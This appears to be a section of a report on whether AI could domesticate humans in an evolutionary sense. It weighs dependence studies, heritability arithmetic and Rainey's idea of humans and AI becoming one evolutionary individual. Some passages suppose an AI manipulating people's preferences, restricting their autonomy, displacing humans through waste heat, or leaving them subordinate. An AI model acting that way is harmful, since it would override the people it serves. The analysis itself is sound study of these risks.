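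An AI could displace people even if it wanted nothing they have. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. If an AI generated 1,200 terawatts on the Earth from a source such as nuclear fusion, about 60 times what people use now, the waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. An AI that started with the power people use today and doubled it every year would reach that level in six years, and three years later the heating would be eight times as strong.

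### Selection without a breeder

An AI that ignored people could still change those who survived, as people unintentionally changed house sparrows and the first chickens. This kind of domestication needs no breeder, budget or purpose, so the cost argument cannot rule it out.

Several writers claim that AI is already domesticating people or soon will, but they often mean something other than evolution. Jones says that dogs came about through proximity, not force. Wolves that lingered near campfires got warmth and scraps, and over generations a new relationship formed. He asks where the campfires of AI are. In what he calls a "Dog AI Life", software orders the groceries and spots illnesses before symptoms appear, and people gradually stop providing for themselves. In a "Cat AI Life", they can still refuse the AI's help or walk away. A "Fish AI Life" is healthy only until something goes wrong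 with the tank. Jones points out that systems already analyse babies' cries, track employees' moods and monitor old people at home. He worries about comfort, dependence and narrower choices, but doesn't claim that people are changing genetically.

The Mercatus Center essay describes domestication as far more plausible than extinction, but there too the word means dependence. The essay compares AI to American urban motorways, which destroyed neighbourhoods but are now hard to remove because so many people rely on them. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) gives manipulating people's preferences and restricting their autonomy as examples of "domesticating" them. "Coevolution" can be used just as loosely. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), it refers to feedback between institutions and AI development and makes no claim about biological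 populations.

In *Smaller brains?*, Brooks (2024), an evolutionary biologist, is writing about actual evolution. He dates the first contact between wolves and people to around 30,000 years ago, much earlier than the conventional date for dogs. People chased away or killed the more reactive wolves, which unintentionally removed some of the genes for skittishness and aggression. He thinks AI might also change humans inadvertently.

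The Mercatus essay predicts that AI surveillance will put disruptive drunks, dissidents and aggressive protesters on no-fly, no-ride and no-bank lists, while compliant people travel in robotaxis. This would be like driving wolves from the camp only if banned people had fewer children as a result and the disruptive behaviour were partly inherited, and the essay claims neither.

### What the biologists propose

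Brooks suggests several ways AI could affect natural selection. If software remembers facts and who did what to whom, people may need less memory of their own and their brains might shrink, which would make births safer. If social media keeps stoking anger and using up time people need for sleep and company, those who can resist it might leave more descendants. People with artificial friends might evolve to be more solitary. Brooks calls predicting evolution a "mug's game" and admits he may well be wrong.

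Brooks's main precedent is doubtful. He says human brains have shrunk over recent millennia because writing and shared knowledge reduced the load on each person's memory. A study reported in PsyPost's *Brains are getting smaller in modern humans* (2021) found that absolute brain size had fallen by about 5.4 per cent, but changes in body size appeared to explain most of the recent change. In 2022 Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data behind a claim that brains shrank about 3,000 years ago, and found no good evidence of a decline. Safer births are also less of an advantage where mothers can have caesareans.

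In a 2025 opinion piece, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg make the more radical suggestion that humans and AI could become a single "evolutionary individual", a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole. Something similar happened when two kinds of microbe merged to form the ancestor of all animal and plant cells. One became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and can no longer live by itself. In their opening passage, reprinted in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025), Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI spread throughout society that emerges partly through economic competition, learns from people and eventually shapes them.

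*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) distinguishes three ways this could come about. For selection to act on humans and AI together, human-AI combinations would have to differ, reproduce, and pass on their differences. The last column of the table uses this report's definition of domestication, not Rainey's.

| Arrangement | What reproduces | Would it domesticate humans? |
|---|---|---|
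| AI persists as infrastructure that people live with | Humans only | Yes, if it changes which inherited human traits become common |
| AI systems copy themselves and evolve alongside humans | Humans and AI separately, with linked fortunes | Possibly, on the human side |
| Each child receives an AI derived from the parents' AI | The human and AI together | Only if human genes also change |

The infrastructure case is the closest to house sparrows, and Rainey says that current language models broadly fit it. The child's AI would need little technology. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, points out that copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's would be enough. Families could then differ in the AI they hand down, and those differences might affect how many children they have. But a family's software could change a great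 deal over ten generations while its genes stayed much the same.

Rainey warns that evolution wouldn't favour humans just because they came first. The part best placed to control information and reproduction might take charge, and humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), however, Hochberg calls such a transition "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many earlier ones also involved a loss of autonomy.

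Rainey describes the analysis as speculative. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), it is meant to clarify how anyone could recognise such a transition.

In one of Rainey's examples, a company could store its routines in an AI, copy the AI into new companies, and keep the employees who comply with it. Competition might then favour the companies whose AI spreads best. But selecting compliant employees doesn't make the next generation of people more compliant unless those employees also have more children than others.

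### Dependence that people learn

There is already some evidence that learned dependence can develop within months. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study covered only the three months before and after the change and was not a randomised trial, so something else may explain part of the fall.

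Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam, taken without the chatbot, than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. People's dependence on AI therefore seems to vary with its design as well as with how much they use it.

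None of this changed anyone's genes, so the Polish doctors' children will be no worse at spotting growths because of it. Dependence can still pass between generations, because children copy their parents and schools stop teaching skills that nobody seems to need. After a century of this, people might be unable to find their way across a city or settle a quarrel without an AI, and a visitor might easily think someone had bred them that way. But a baby from that population raised somewhere without AI would presumably learn both skills as well as anyone else.

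Trut's team could test whether tameness was inherited by moving fox embryos between tame and aggressive mothers. Researchers can't experiment on people like that, but they can compare twins, adopted children, or siblings who inherited different genetic variants. These comparisons would show whether the dependence was learned, and so whether a different upbringing could undo it. If it were inherited, undoing it would take many more generations of selection or genetic engineering.

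### What inherited change would require

AI would cause inherited change through selection only if it led people with certain genes to have more surviving children than others. If AI companions led everyone to have a quarter fewer children, the population would shrink, but no gene would systematically become more common.

Suppose instead that the fifth of people most drawn to AI company have 1.2 children on average, while everyone else has 1.6, and that the attraction has a heritability of 0.4. If each person is counted once for every child they have, the average parent is about 0.07 standard deviations less drawn to AI company than the average person. By the breeder's equation, the next generation would be about 0.03 standard deviations less drawn to it. At that rate, a shift of 3 standard deviations would take about 100 generations, or 2,700 years, compared with 135 years under strict breeding.

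The shift in this example is also away from AI. Wolves that tolerated people probably got more food and raised more pups, but people who spend every evening with a chatbot may well have fewer children. If so, natural selection would make people harder to captivate, as Brooks suggests might happen with social media. This would still be domestication in the niche sense, which doesn't imply docility. Some rats evolved resistance to the poison warfarin within about a decade of its introduction, and they too were adapting to surroundings that people had made.

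Selection would make people more dependent on AI only if dependent people had more children. They might, since an AI that found people partners, managed their money and helped look after their children could make parenthood easier for those who trusted it most. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

The table sets out what researchers would need to find before they could conclude that AI was causing inherited change.

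| Finding | Could learning alone explain it? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People do worse when they lose access to AI | Yes | Some, from short studies |
| Genes account for some of the differences in how people use AI | No | Only for related behaviour, such as internet use |
| Where AI is common, people with those genes have more or fewer children than they otherwise would | No | None known |
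| Those genes become commoner or rarer in the next generation as a result | No | None, and too little time has passed |

In a 2017 study of about 8,500 British twins aged 16, Ziada Ayorech and colleagues estimated heritabilities of 24 to 39 per cent for different kinds of online activity. Genes probably have some influence on people's use of AI too. Selection requires such heritable differences, but they are not enough to produce it.

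Researchers can already look for selection in living people by combining genetic data with measures of reproductive success, as PsyPost describes. In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues reported that Icelanders with more of the genetic variants linked to long schooling tended to have fewer children. The average genetic score for schooling fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade among people born between 1910 and 1990. At that rate, it would take 3,000 years to fall by 3 standard deviations. These people were all born long before chatbots, so researchers could use the trend as a baseline when looking for an effect of AI. They would have to separate the effect of AI use from those of wealth, education and city life, which also affect family size.

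No published study appears to have linked AI use, number of children and heritable traits in this way. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology says that AI already influences people's choice of partner, but its statement gives no measurements. Dating apps certainly affect who meets whom, but a change in who has children with whom doesn't make a gene more common unless it also changes how many children people have. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how human and AI populations evolve together. It assumes that AI affects human reproduction, so it isn't evidence that the effect exists.

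It is also too early for much evidence. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the oldest children born since then are not yet four. Researchers will be able to measure selection before those children become parents, but they will first need to know how many children today's young adults end up having, which for most of them won't be clear until the 2040s.

AI products may change too quickly to have a consistent effect. Rice fields offered junglefowl much the same benefits for centuries, whereas an app popular today may disappear before its users' children grow up, and the next one may favour different people. Most northern Europeans can digest milk as adults, but this ability became common only because dairying lasted for thousands of years. The genetic variant responsible was still rare among people who died in a battle in northern Germany around 1200 BCE. A superintelligence that ran the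 planet the same way for millennia would provide a much steadier niche than today's technology companies do.

Selection could be much faster if people could have children only with an AI's involvement, a case that Rainey treats as borderline between infrastructure and a true evolutionary individual. Some fertility clinics already use AI to rank embryos from images by their chance of producing a pregnancy. In a trial of 1,066 patients published in 2024, Peter Illingworth and colleagues found that 46.5 per cent became pregnant when software chose the embryo and 48.2 per cent when embryologists did. Nobody designed the software to favour any adult trait, but if embryos that look promising at five days differ genetically from the rest in some lasting way, the software selects for that difference anyway. Embryologists were already choosing by eye, so AI would be responsible only for the effect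 of choosing differently from them.
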